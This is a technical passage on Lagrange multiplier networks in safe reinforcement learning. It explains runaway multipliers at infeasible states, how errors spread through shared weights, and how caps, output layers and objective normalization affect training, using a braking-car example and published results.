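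In a simulator, one can separate the causes by measurement. Running the current policy from the state many times gives the policy's true cost there. If that cost is below d, the critic's estimate is wrong. If it is above d, one can train a second policy from the same state to minimize only cost. If this policy's cost is below d, the state is feasible. A higher cost suggests that the state is infeasible but doesn't prove it, because the second policy may also have failed to learn.

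### Thresholds that depend on the state

A tolerance stops the multiplier from growing at an infeasible state only if it is at least as large as the lowest achievable cost there. For the car with 30 metres left, that would mean raising the threshold d from 1 to about 15. Using that threshold at every state would allow cars to drive into the margin even when they could easily stop.

Bohez and colleagues suggest letting the bound depend on the state, because some states, such as a pendulum still swinging up, can't meet a fixed one. They say their approach would still apply, but they did not test a state-dependent bound for this purpose. In their closest experiment, a robot's required minimum speed varied between runs and was given to the networks as an input. One set of networks handled all the speeds in the training range of 0 to 0.5 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, the robot no longer met the constraint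 and used far more power.

For the car, d(s) could be 1 wherever the car can stop and about 15 with 30 metres left. The threshold has to be slightly above the lowest achievable cost. If the two were equal, no policy could make g(s) negative, so the multiplier could never fall, as with a limit of zero.

The main drawback of this remedy is having to find the thresholds. This requires estimating the lowest achievable cost, which means solving a second reinforcement learning problem in which the only aim is safety. If the estimate is too low, the multiplier still grows without limit, and if it is too high, the policy may take avoidable risks.

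### Giving reward less weight where violation is likely

Ganai and colleagues avoid estimating the lowest cost. Their method, RESPO, trains another network p(s) to estimate the probability that even the safest policy will run into a violation from state s. The policy then minimizes

(1 − p(s)) (−v(s) + λ v_c(s)) + p(s) v_c(s)

Where p(s) = 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian with a threshold of zero. Where p(s) = 1, reward and the multiplier both drop out, leaving only the cost, with a weight of 1. The policy therefore picks the safest action at an infeasible state without needing a huge multiplier. At p(s) = 0.5 and λ = 2, reward has a weight of 0.5 and cost has a weight of 1.5.

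The multiplier's update contains the same factor 1 − p(s), which makes the contribution of infeasible states small but not zero. The training target for p(s) is 1 during a violation and otherwise the discount factor times p at the next state. For the car with 30 metres left, the violation begins 20 steps later, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the estimate of p(s) is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The state therefore still raises the multiplier, by 18% of the amount it would without the factor. Because the threshold is zero, nothing ever lowers the multiplier. RESPO therefore slows the multiplier's growth but doesn't stop it, and its implementation also caps λ.

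The multiplier in RESPO is a scalar, although the formula would work equally well with λ(s). On six tasks from three suites of simulated robots, RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the methods with safety constraints. Where another method earned more, it had several times as many violations. These results support the weighting, but they don't show how it would interact with a multiplier network.

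The method adds another network that is sensitive to its learning rate. Ganai and colleagues set this rate between those of the policy and the multiplier. Making it ten times higher or lower cut the reward by about half, and changing it by a factor of 100 left almost no reward. If p(s) learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, so it treats states the policy hasn't learned to handle yet as infeasible. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier becomes very large before p(s) can identify the infeasible states.

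### Constraints that every state can meet

Some tasks allow a constraint that can be met in every state. Zhao and colleagues use one in SiLRI, the method they tested on real robot arms. A human operator can take over from the robot at any time, and the constraint limits how far the robot's action may be from the one the operator would typically take in the same state. The robot can always satisfy it by taking that action.

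The operator isn't equally reliable everywhere, so the limit varies. When picking up a decorative knot, for example, people make nearly the same movement each time, but their movements differ much more when they try to hang it on a small hook. SiLRI fits a network to the operator's actions, which outputs a mean action β(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The policy outputs an action π(s), and the multiplier network takes gradient steps to increase the average of

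λ(s) (‖π(s) − β(s)‖² − 6σ(s) − 0.1)

The expression in brackets is the violation. The factor 6 is the number of dimensions in which the arm moves, and 0.1 is a tolerance. The limit on the squared distance is 0.4 when σ(s) = 0.05 and 1.3 when σ(s) = 0.2. A squared distance of 0.6 therefore raises the multiplier in the first case, where the operator is consistent, and lowers it in the second, where the operator is not. If the robot copies the mean action exactly, the violation is −0.1 or less, so every state has an action that lowers the multiplier.

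The eight tasks included opening a cabinet, inserting a USB plug and folding a rag. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method that learns from human corrections without such a constraint. On the knot task, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test trials. HIL-SERL and another reinforcement learning method, ConRFT, failed in every trial, and a method that only imitates the operator succeeded in about half. When the experimenters moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success rate fell to 53%.

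The multiplier stayed moderate. On the cabinet task, its average rose above 1 while the robot still acted very differently from the operator, and then settled at about 0.3. We can't attribute this to the constraint alone, because SiLRI also uses a very low learning rate for the multiplier network and rescales the policy's loss when λ(s) is large. Zhao and colleagues did not test the constraint without these measures. When they replaced the multiplier with a constant of 0.5 on one task, the robot learned just as quickly at first, but its performance dropped later as the operator's less skilful corrections accumulated.

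This remedy requires an operator, who recorded 20 demonstrations per task and then supervised 40 to 65 minutes of training. In states the operator never visited, β(s) and σ(s) are extrapolations. The constraint also keeps the robot only as safe as the operator whose actions it stays close to, so it is not a safety limit in itself. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, could satisfy such a constraint by braking as a human driver would and still hit the obstacle.

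## How an error at one state spreads to others

The runaway multiplier of an infeasible state also affects other states, because they share the network's weights. The size of the effect depends on how much the two states rely on the same weights.

### What one update does to every state

Suppose an update uses a single sampled state x' where the constraint is violated. It moves the weights in the direction that raises λ(x') fastest, which is the gradient ∇λ(x'). If another state x depends on the same weights in the same way, its multiplier rises too. If x depends on different weights, its multiplier hardly moves, and if it depends on the same weights in the opposite way, its multiplier falls. To measure this overlap, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products:

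K(x, x') = ∇λ(x) · ∇λ(x')

For a small change Δw in the weights, λ(x) changes by about ∇λ(x) · Δw. Plain dual ascent sets Δw to η times the sum of g(x')∇λ(x') over the batch, where η is the learning rate α divided by the batch size. Substituting gives

change in λ(x) ≈ η Σ K(x, x') g(x')

with the sum running over the sampled states x'. In a table, the change at a sampled state x would be ηg(x). The two rules agree only if K(x, x) is 1 at every state and K is 0 between any two different states.

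For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that ascent on a network's weights is not ascent on the multiplier function. The network distorts the step in two ways. K(x, x) acts as a separate learning rate for each state, so the same violation moves the multiplier four times as far at a state where K(x, x) is 4 as at one where it is 1. And when K between two different states is nonzero, a violation at one also changes the multiplier at the other.

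The formula is a first-order approximation, and K changes with the weights. Adam's rescaling alters the size of the overlap but doesn't remove it.

### A dangerous state next to a safe one

In state A, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and has about 39.9 metres left, but it needs 40 metres to stop. In state B, it has the same speed and 50 metres left, so it can wait before braking. The limit d on the expected cost is 0.3. At A, the expected cost is 1.3 even under full braking, so the state is infeasible and the violation is 1. At B, the policy brakes late and has an expected cost of 0.1, so the violation is −0.2. K is 1 for each state with itself and 0.8 between A and B, η is 0.1, and every update samples each state once.

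| | Change at A per step | Change at B per step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | None, already at zero | A = 10, B = 0 |
| Network | 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.084 | 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 | A = 8.4, B = 6 |

The correct multiplier at B is zero, but the network raises it to 6 if nothing else changes. The slack at B pushes the multiplier back down only weakly, because the cost there is never negative and the slack therefore never exceeds d, while the violation at A can be far larger. Zhang and colleagues used a default tolerance of 0.1, which leaves safe states even less slack.

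Now suppose that braking early at B would lower the cost from 0.1 to 0 but also lower the reward by 0.5. The policy brakes late when λ(B) = 0. The penalty on late braking is 0.1 × λ(B), which exceeds 0.5 once λ(B) passes 5, after 84 steps. From then on the policy brakes early, although braking late was within the limit. The slack at B grows to 0.3, but λ(B) still rises by 0.05 per step.

The result depends on how often each state is sampled. With late braking at B and n samples of B for every sample of A, λ(B) changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2n) per step. It rises when n is below 4, and the two effects cancel at n = 4. At n = 5 the change is negative, so λ(B) would have stayed at zero.

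Needless caution can push n below this level. The policy network also shares its weights across states, so once it brakes early at B, it tends to brake early in the states that lead to B. The car then reaches the 50-metre mark at less than 20 m/s, and B disappears from the new data. If this caution also keeps the car out of A, updates at both states stop and λ(B) stays too high.

### Penalties that fade when the data stops

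The opposite error affects hazards that the policy has learned to avoid. Let H be a state where the car can stop only if it brakes at once, and suppose the policy needs λ(H) = 2 to brake in time. The policy now slows down earlier and no longer reaches H. A table would keep λ(H) at 2 indefinitely.

In a network, updates at safe states can erase the multiplier learned at H. Suppose a safe state has a multiplier of 1, a slack of 0.2, and an overlap of K = 0.8 with H. Its overlap with itself is K = 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each update correctly lowers the safe state's multiplier by 0.02, but also lowers λ(H) by 0.016. After 50 updates, the safe state's multiplier is zero and λ(H) has fallen from 2 to 1.2. Updates at other safe states can lower it further. When the car next enters H, the penalty is too weak, the constraint is violated, and λ(H) has to rise again. This cycle can occur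 even if the learning rates satisfy the stability condition for each state separately.

Machine learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, meaning that training on new data overwrites what a network learned from data it no longer receives. Zhang and colleagues say that forgetting and excessive penalties near hazards make oscillation worse in multiplier networks. However, none of their experiments isolates forgetting, so the argument that it contributes relies on reasoning about the mechanism.

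### What a replay buffer changes

A replay buffer delays forgetting because training batches still include old states. The buffer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments holds 2 million steps, half of the 4 million in a training run. Suppose the car is in state H for 1% of the first million steps and never again. When the buffer fills up, those 10,000 visits make up 0.5% of it, so a batch of 256 contains H 1.3 times on average. If the buffer discards its oldest data first, it loses these visits over the next million steps. After that, no batch contains H, so training no longer corrects errors in λ(H) that come from updates at other states.

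Some algorithms lack even this protection. Fischer and colleagues trained their driving policy and its multiplier with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates.

A buffer also doesn't change K, so the multiplier at B still rises whenever A appears in a batch. The buffer can even prolong this error. If the policy crashes often early in training, the buffer fills with infeasible states, and replaying those states keeps raising their neighbours' multipliers long after the policy has stopped visiting them.

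It also doesn't supply new evidence about H. The multiplier's update uses the cost critic's estimate for the action the policy would now take at H, but the buffer contains only the outcomes of earlier actions. If the policy's current action was never tried at H, the estimate is an extrapolation and may wrongly indicate slack.

### Maps of the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues plotted the multiplier as a heatmap over a simulated robot's position at several velocities. They compared plain ascent with their own method, which trains the network by regression towards a dual target and adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Under their method, the multipliers rose with speed around the obstacles, since a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell with speed inside them, since a faster robot leaves sooner. Under plain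 ascent, the multipliers separated dangerous areas from safe ones poorly, and at high speeds they were high almost everywhere.

In the other task, the robot had to drive anticlockwise around a circle without crossing a boundary. With the robot at rest, the map from the proposed method was symmetric, as the physics requires. When the robot moved east, the high values shifted right, mostly to the lower right, where its momentum and turn were most likely to carry it over the boundary. The plain-ascent map did not show this dependence on velocity.

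The formula for K predicts this uniformly high map. The robot rarely reached extreme speeds during training, so the multipliers at those speeds came mostly from updates at other states. But each multiplier network was trained with its own policy, so the high multipliers may instead have been the correct response, if the plain-ascent policy really did hit obstacles at high speed. A separate comparison is better evidence because only the multiplier's update rule differed, and plain ascent again oscillated more.

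Heatmaps can show that a multiplier ignores speed or breaks a symmetry of the task, but not whether a value of 3 should have been 2. Inside an obstacle, there is no correct value to compare with, because the robot is already incurring a cost of 1 and the state is infeasible. Elsewhere, one could check the map by running the policy from a grid of states and seeing whether the multiplier is zero wherever the measured cost is below the limit. Detecting forgetting would require a series of maps from the same run.

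### Why not store the multipliers?

The overlap that harms B is also the reason for using a network, because a car almost never returns to exactly the same speed and distance. In a table with η = 0.1, a state visited once with a violation of 1 would get a multiplier of 0.1 and never be updated again. Suppose instead that a network is trained on a batch of ten nearby states, each with a violation of 1, and K is 0.8 between any two of them. One update raises each state's multiplier by 0.1 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 0.82. It also raises the multipliers of similar states that the car has never visited.

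Storing multipliers works better when training revisits the same samples. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised problems in which a limit must hold at almost every data point. Its theory treats the multiplier as a function λ(z) of the data point z, but its training procedure stores one number for each training sample. Updating one sample's multiplier therefore leaves the others unchanged.

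They also show why a smooth network may be unable to represent the right multipliers. The optimal λ(z) is the effect of the constraint at z on the best attainable objective, divided by how likely z is to be sampled, so it can be very large in rarely sampled regions. In one of their examples, a number θ must be as close to 1 as possible while satisfying θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. Only the constraint at x = 0 matters, so the entire multiplier is concentrated at that point. This violates the assumption that nearby states have similar multipliers.

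In reinforcement learning, one could store a multiplier with each entry in the replay buffer. For 2 million entries, this would take only a few megabytes. But with a full buffer, a batch size of 256 and one update per driving step, each entry would be sampled about once every 7,800 steps. Ten updates to its multiplier would take about 78,000 steps, and the policy could change a lot in that time. A new state would also have no multiplier until it had been stored and sampled.

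Another option is to store a few multipliers and share each one among many samples. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a supervised method that raises a shared multiplier by the average absolute violation of an equality constraint. Taking the absolute value keeps errors in opposite directions from canceling out, but every sample still gets the same penalty weight.

### How flexible the multiplier model should be

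In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (2020), Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues use a *multiplier model*, which takes a description of a constraint and outputs its multiplier. They examine what is lost by using this model instead of a separate multiplier for each constraint. Their constraints concern fairness, such as requiring a classifier's error rate for each group of people to be close to its overall error rate.

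Using a linear model is equivalent to replacing the constraints with weighted sums of them. For example, if all fast states of the car share one multiplier, K is 1 between any two of them, and training can enforce the limit only on average over those states.

The guarantee for more flexible models likewise bounds a measure of violation that depends on which multipliers the model can produce. If the model can output only one common value, the measure is the average violation. If it can output 1 for every violated constraint and 0 for the rest, whatever the pattern of violations, the measure is the total violation, so each constraint must hold approximately. For a tolerance ε, the objective is within √ε of the best feasible value and the measured violation is at most G√ε + ε, where G bounds the range of the objective. With ε = 0.01 and G = 1, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.11.

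The theorem assumes that training has already reached an approximate equilibrium between the predictor and the multiplier model, so it doesn't apply to a run that is still oscillating. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method solves a different problem from the one posed, because it guarantees only that combinations of constraints hold. The reviewer noted that a safety application can have tens of thousands of constraints, each of which must hold.

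Narasimhan and colleagues tested models of different sizes on a classifier that predicts which US communities have high crime rates, with 535 group constraints. Each hidden layer had 50 units. The table gives the 95th-percentile constraint violation, averaged over five runs. A negative value means that at least 95% of the constraints held.

| Multiplier model | Violation in training | Violation on new data | Error rate on new data |
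|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| One common multiplier | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| One hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Two hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Three hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The larger models enforced more of the constraints but made the classifier less accurate. Even the largest model left some constraints violated on new data. A second theorem in the paper suggests a limit to how much added flexibility can help, because the possible gap between violations in training and on new data grows with the complexity of the multiplier model and with its largest output.

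These results support using at least two hidden layers, but they come from supervised learning, where the data doesn't depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers of 256 units and did not report a comparison of sizes. A larger network can separate hazards from their safe neighbours more sharply, but doesn't always. It may also need a lower learning rate, because K is a sum over weights and usually grows with the network's width.

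The output layer also affects how errors spread. With softplus, the gradient of λ contains the factor 1 − e^(−λ), which is 0.95 at λ = 3 but only 0.095 at λ = 0.1. A state's factor appears twice in its correction of its own multiplier, but only once in a neighbour's effect on that multiplier. Suppose the overlaps before softplus are the same as for A and B, with λ(A) = 3 and λ(B) = 0.1. Stopping λ(B) from rising then takes about 40 samples of B per sample of A, instead of 4. Softplus slows all changes near zero, but it weakens the safe state's correction the most.

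If the multiplier is an extra output of the critic, as in the design of Bohez and colleagues, the critic's updates also change the weights it shares with the multiplier, so the multiplier can drift between its own updates.

### Which inputs the network receives

A multiplier network gives the same multiplier to any two states with the same inputs. If the car's network received distance but not speed, it would give the same multiplier at 10 m/s and 20 m/s with 30 metres left, although the car can stop in time only at 10 m/s. In a search-ranking task, Narasimhan and colleagues described each query by the average features of its documents, so two queries with the same average got the same multiplier. Bohez and colleagues' four-legged robot couldn't sense the rough terrain directly, so they added a memory layer, which can infer hidden conditions from earlier observations.

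Even when the inputs distinguish all the states, their encoding affects K. In a linear model, λ(s) = w · φ(s), K is the dot product φ(s) · φ(s') of the input vectors. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, so that it can't stop with 30 metres left but can with 60. If the inputs are a constant 1, the speed divided by 20, and the distance divided by 50, the input vectors are (1, 1, 0.6) at 30 metres and (1, 1, 1.2) at 60. K is 2.36 for the infeasible state with itself and 2.72 between the two states. A violation at 30 metres therefore raises the multiplier at 60 metres more than it raises the multiplier at 30.

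If a single input, the shortfall in stopping distance divided by 10, replaces speed and distance, the input vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −2). K is then 2 for the infeasible state with itself and −1 between the two states, so the same violation now lowers the multiplier at the safe state. A network with hidden layers can learn such a feature, but until it does, errors spread between states that merely have similar raw inputs. For most robots, nobody has a formula for the shortfall, but simpler inputs such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed towards it may still help the network tell dangerous states from safe ones.

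## Limiting the size of the multiplier

The multiplier λ keeps growing at infeasible states, and the simplest remedy is to cap it at a maximum value, λ_max. The usual output layers use softplus, the exponential function or ReLU, which is max(0, x), where x is the network's raw output. These functions keep λ from being negative, but they let it grow without limit as x rises.

The exponential makes the multiplier grow faster as it gets larger. With λ = eˣ, the slope of λ with respect to x is λ itself, so a gradient step moves x by ηgλ and λ by about ηgλ², where η is the learning rate and g the violation. If ηg = 0.01, a multiplier that starts at 1 reaches 2 after about 50 steps and 10 after about 90, and it passes any limit shortly after step 100. With softplus, it would only reach about 1.5 by step 100. ReLU has zero slope wherever x is negative, so a new violation at such a state can't raise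 the multiplier there. Only updates at other states can, through the shared weights.

### Ways to impose a cap

When the multiplier is a single scalar λ, the code resets it to λ_max whenever an update takes it higher. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) does this with a multiplier that keeps adapting after training. The policy's weights are frozen, and λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if the cost was below it, within the limits of 0 and λ_max. The multiplier lowered the average cost in all five simulated environments and the final return in four, compared with the same kind of policy without it.

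Kwon and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ lowers the expected predicted cost at a rate equal to that cost's variance across actions. Once the policy almost always picks low-cost actions, this variance is close to zero, so raising λ further changes almost nothing. In their setting, capping λ above that point therefore sacrifices little safety.

A multiplier network computes λ(s) from its weights, so there is no stored value for the code to reset. The usual substitute is to clip the output at λ_max. If the clip is applied only in the policy's loss, the raw output can keep growing past λ_max. In an earlier example, the multiplier of a feasible state climbed to 500 while the policy was still learning. With a cap of 100, the policy's loss would never use a multiplier above 100. But if the slack later lowers the raw output by 0.001 per update, the penalty starts to fall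 only after 400,000 updates.

If the multiplier's loss also uses the clipped value, the gradient is zero above the cap, so the unclipped value stops growing. However, the multiplier then can't decrease either when the constraint is slack at that state. A better rule drops the gradient above the cap only when it would raise the multiplier.

This rule also protects neighbouring states. In the earlier example of the infeasible state A and its safe neighbour B, λ(B) wrongly rose to 6. With a cap of 5, λ(A) reaches the cap after 60 steps, when λ(B) is 3.6. From then on, updates at A raise the multipliers only when updates at B have pulled λ(A) back below 5, which happens in about one step out of six. The slack at B outweighs these increases, so λ(B) returns to zero after about 500 more steps. If the clip acted only in the policy's loss, λ(B) would keep rising.

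Yu and colleagues bound the weights instead. In the version of their algorithm that they analyse, each update ends by moving the multiplier network's weights to the nearest point of a bounded set. If the states are also bounded, this bounds the multiplier, but only loosely, because the amounts by which the layers can stretch their inputs multiply. If each of three layers can stretch its input fivefold and the state vector has length 2, the output can reach 250, even ignoring biases. Projecting the weights to reduce the multiplier at one state can also change it at others. If the projection scales down the last layer of a network with a linear output to bring one multiplier from 500 to 100, a multiplier of 2 at another state falls to 0.4.

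Their experiments used gradient clipping as a practical substitute for the projection. Clipping limits the length of each step, but many short steps in the same direction can still move the weights any distance. Zhang and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that the multipliers stay bounded, arguing that a network on a bounded state space always has a bounded output. This is true for any fixed weights, but the bound can grow as the weights do. Their algorithm caps the penalty factor ρ but not the multiplier.

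A scaled sigmoid output, λ_max/(1 + e⁻ˣ), also enforces the cap, since it lies between 0 and λ_max for every x. It needs no special rule for gradients, but its slope varies greatly, which causes the problems described below. Its starting value is also high. With a cap of 100, x = 0 gives λ = 50, so a new network penalizes cost heavily at every state unless the output bias is set lower. A bias of −4.6 gives a starting multiplier of about 1.

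### How large the cap must be

Suppose the reward is 5θ − θ²/2 and the constraint is θ ≤ 0. Without the constraint, the reward is highest at θ = 5. With a multiplier λ, the policy maximizes 5θ − θ²/2 − λθ, which peaks at θ = 5 − λ. The constraint therefore holds only if λ is at least 5, and the optimal multiplier is 5.

A cap of 10 doesn't change this solution, though it may cut off some overshoot during training. With a cap of 3, the multiplier rises to 3 and stays there, and the policy settles at θ = 2, which still violates the constraint. The training curves look stable, which can easily make it seem that a low cap has fixed the problem.

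The remaining violation depends on the curvature of the reward. If the reward is 5θ − 0.1θ², a cap of 3 leaves θ at 10 instead of 2. When the policy chooses between separate actions, a low cap can leave the constraint with no effect. In the earlier braking example, the car switches from soft to hard braking at λ = 0.4, so with a cap of 0.3 it always brakes softly.

A capped multiplier acts as a fixed penalty once training has settled. Over the range from 0 to λ_max, the Lagrangian is largest at λ = λ_max if the constraint is violated and at λ = 0 if there is slack. The policy therefore faces a penalty of λ_max × max(0, g). A theorem in *SafeRL-Kit* states that a fixed penalty of this form, with weight κ, has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Capping the multiplier therefore leaves the solutions unchanged if λ_max is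 at least that large.

*SafeRL-Kit* also turns the theorem into an algorithm, exact penalty optimization (EPO), which replaces the multiplier network with a constant κ. In a simulated driving task with a speed limit, the cost sometimes failed to converge when κ was too small, but all sufficiently large values gave nearly identical learning curves. *SafeRL-Kit* recommends a value above 5. On this task, EPO averaged a reward of 685 per episode at a cost of 5.4, compared with 632 at a cost of 7.8 for FAC, which uses a multiplier network. On a more realistic driving simulator, EPO reached its destination more often than FAC (73% against 68%) but had a higher cost (4.3 against 3.3). The multiplier network therefore had no clear advantage over a well-chosen constant in these tests.

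A value like 5 doesn't transfer to other tasks, because the optimal multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. If every reward in the example is multiplied by 10, the optimal multiplier rises from 5 to 50. The cap of 10, which was harmless before, now leaves θ at 4. Anyone who rescales the rewards has to rescale the cap too.

The ratio of gradient norms that Ma and colleagues used to choose their infeasibility threshold can be used to estimate the optimal multipliers. A cap has to exceed the largest optimal multiplier, so a high percentile of this ratio, with some margin, is a better basis for the cap than the average.

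We can also bound the average violation without knowing any multiplier. Suppose some policy meets the limit at every starting state, and the values of any two policies differ by at most R. Compared with that policy, one that violates the limit can gain at most R in reward, and its penalty is λ_max times its average violation. The best policy for the capped problem therefore has an average violation of at most R/λ_max. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, R is 100, so guaranteeing an average violation of at most 0.1 requires a cap of 1,000. This cap is usually far larger than necessary, since in the example above a cap of 5 already removes the violation completely.

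Sometimes no finite cap on the multiplier is high enough. In an example by Boero and colleagues, the whole multiplier is concentrated at a single point, and any finite cap leaves some constraint violation near that point.

The cap also should not be too high, because the multiplier amplifies the cost critic's errors. In Yu and colleagues' convergence proof, the bound on the error in the policy's gradient includes the cost critic's error multiplied by λ_max. In the earlier braking example, an error of 0.02 changed the policy's choice at λ(s) = 100. With a cap of 20, the same error adds a penalty of at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 difference in reward between the two actions, so the choice no longer changes. For these two actions, any cap above 0.4 and below 40 would work. If the critic's error were 2, the upper limit would fall to 0.4, and no cap would work until the critic improved.

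### The argument that a large cap is harmless

Yu and colleagues also argue that the capped problem approaches the original one as the cap grows. In their formulation, the original problem has two parts. At starting states where the constraint can be met, the policy should maximize reward without violating it. At infeasible starting states, the policy should ignore reward and make the worst violation as small as possible. Since nobody knows in advance which states are which, their algorithm minimizes the same expression everywhere:

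−v(s) + λ(s) v_h(s)

where v_h(s) is the worst violation along the path from s.

The proof splits the average of this expression into feasible and infeasible starts. At feasible starts, it is the ordinary Lagrangian, whose multipliers are finite, so a sufficiently large cap makes no difference. At infeasible starts, v_h(s) is positive under every policy, so the best multiplier is always λ_max. Dividing the expression by λ_max, which doesn't change its minimum, gives

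v_h(s) − v(s)/λ_max

As λ_max grows, the reward term vanishes and only the violation is left, as the original problem demands.

The argument assumes that each of the two problems has a unique optimal solution and that the policy's choices at feasible states are independent of those at infeasible ones. A policy network breaks the second assumption because it uses the same weights for all states, so a large λ_max at infeasible states can distort behaviour at feasible ones. Even a table of actions might break it, because a path that starts in an infeasible state may later pass through feasible ones, and the actions there affect both parts. For example, a car that has intruded into the safety margin can reverse out of it.

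A limit also doesn't determine which finite value is large enough. For the car 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, a multiplier of 20 was enough to make it brake fully. The experiments don't show which value is large enough either, because the multiplier networks had a softplus output and the published hyperparameters include no value for λ_max.

### How the output layer changes the learning rate

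A cap affects the final solution, but the output layer also determines how fast the multiplier gets there. With plain gradient steps, the slope of the output layer enters a state's own update twice, as it did for softplus in the discussion of shared weights:

change in λ ≈ ηg × slope²

The table gives the squared slope, which is the factor by which the output layer multiplies the learning rate of λ.

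| Output layer | λ = 0.01 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 | λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.0001 | 25 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| Sigmoid, cap of 100 | 0.0001 | 23 | 625 | 0.98 |

The slope of the capped sigmoid is λ(1 − λ/100), which is 25 at the midpoint and 0.99 at λ = 99. For the same violation, the multiplier therefore moves about 640 times more slowly at 99 than at 50. This slowdown is called *saturation*. It protects the neighbours of an infeasible state, because a flat output passes less of the gradient to the shared weights. But it also delays recovery if the state turns out to be feasible. The return from 99 to 50 takes as long as the climb if the slack and the violation are the same size, but slack is usually smaller. With a violation of 1 and a slack of 0.1, the return takes ten times as long.

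The steep middle of the sigmoid causes the opposite problem. In the earlier model of a policy with a lagging critic, the highest stable multiplier rate was 0.06 with a curvature of 0.2 and a critic rate of 0.1. If the optimal multiplier is 5, this limit stays at about 0.06 with softplus but drops to 0.0027 with the capped sigmoid and 0.0024 with the exponential. If the optimal multiplier is 50, the sigmoid's limit is 0.0001. Replacing softplus with a sigmoid to stop runaway growth can therefore cause oscillation unless the learning rate is also lowered. Adam doesn't remove these differences, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight but not for each state.

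With all three output layers, the multiplier changes slowly when it is near zero. Suppose a state has been safe for so long that its softplus multiplier has fallen to 0.01, and then the policy changes and causes a violation of 1 there. With η = 0.01, a multiplier stored in a table would rise from 0.01 to 0.4, where the car switches to hard braking, in 39 updates. A softplus multiplier takes about 10,100. Updates at other dangerous states can shorten this delay because they change the same network weights. The multiplier also takes a long time to get this low. With a slack of 0.1, it needs about 104,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.01.

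A lower limit on x shortens the delay. If the multiplier can't fall below 0.1, it takes about 900 updates to rise to 0.4. However, every safe state then keeps a small penalty. This is harmless where the cost is zero, but it makes the policy slightly too cautious where the cost is positive and within the limit.

Softplus with a clip is easier to tune than a scaled sigmoid because the squared slope of softplus is close to 1 for all but small multipliers, but the clip requires a hand-written gradient rule at the cap.

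### Normalizing the policy's objective

Bohez and colleagues limit what a large multiplier can do to the policy, in addition to limiting the multiplier itself. For their four-legged robot, λ weights the minimum-speed requirement. At the start of training the robot can't walk, the constraint is violated, and λ may grow very large before it learns. To keep the policy's objective from growing along with λ, they divide it by 1 + λ:

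[λ (Q_r(s, a) − V) − Q_c(s, a)] / (1 + λ)

Here Q_r is the critic's estimate of future speed, V is the required amount, and Q_c is the estimate of future power use. The two terms now have weights of λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ), which sum to 1. The result is a *convex combination*, a weighted average that always lies between the two terms.

For a safety limit, the reward would get the weight 1/(1 + λ) and the violation the weight λ/(1 + λ). In the earlier batch of 256 states, the infeasible state with λ(s) = 500 would then contribute a gradient of norm at most 1, like any other state, instead of up to 501. Because 1 + λ(s) is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which action is best at that state. But when a policy network has to compromise between states, dangerous states have less influence than under the plain Lagrangian.

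The network outputs the logarithm of the multiplier, λ' = log λ, which keeps λ positive. λ' is restricted to a range whose upper end is log λ_max, where 1/(1 + λ_max) = ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, λ_max is 99, λ' can't exceed about 4.6, and the weight on power use never falls below 1%.

The multiplier's update follows the gradient of only the first term in this formula's numerator, λ(Q_r − V). This lowers λ when the robot is faster than required and raises it when the robot is too slow. Using the gradient of the whole fraction would be wrong because the derivative with respect to λ, (Q_r − V + Q_c)/(1 + λ)², is zero when the excess speed and the power use cancel out, rather than when the constraint is exactly met. This derivative would also be tiny at large λ, so the multiplier would saturate.

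The method starts λ' at its upper limit, so the robot first learns to meet the speed requirement with almost no regard for power use, and learns to save power later. This suits a task in which doing nothing violates the constraint. If the constraint were a safety limit, starting this high would first produce a car that brakes immediately from any distance. If slack in the constraint lowered the multiplier by only 0.001 per update, a multiplier that started at 99 would take 99,000 updates to reach zero. The pseudocode in the appendix uses max(0, λ(s)) instead of the logarithm and has no upper limit, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two versions.

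### What Bohez and colleagues found

The first experiments used three standard simulated tasks. The policy had to keep the average reward per step above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, while using as little force as possible. The table compares this policy with one trained without a force penalty and one trained on the task's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low force. Each cell gives the average reward and the force penalty.

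| Task | Constrained | No force penalty | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.891 / 0.30 | 0.885 / 1.92 | 0.895 / 0.73 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.961 / 5.6 | 0.964 / 37.2 | 0.952 / 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.869 / 21.6 | 0.953 / 26.8 | 0.957 / 29.6 |

The constrained policy used the least force in every task. When walking, it also earned less reward, because walking more slowly saves force. Its average of 0.869 is below the limit because the robot first has to accelerate. In the second half of the episodes, the average was 0.903.

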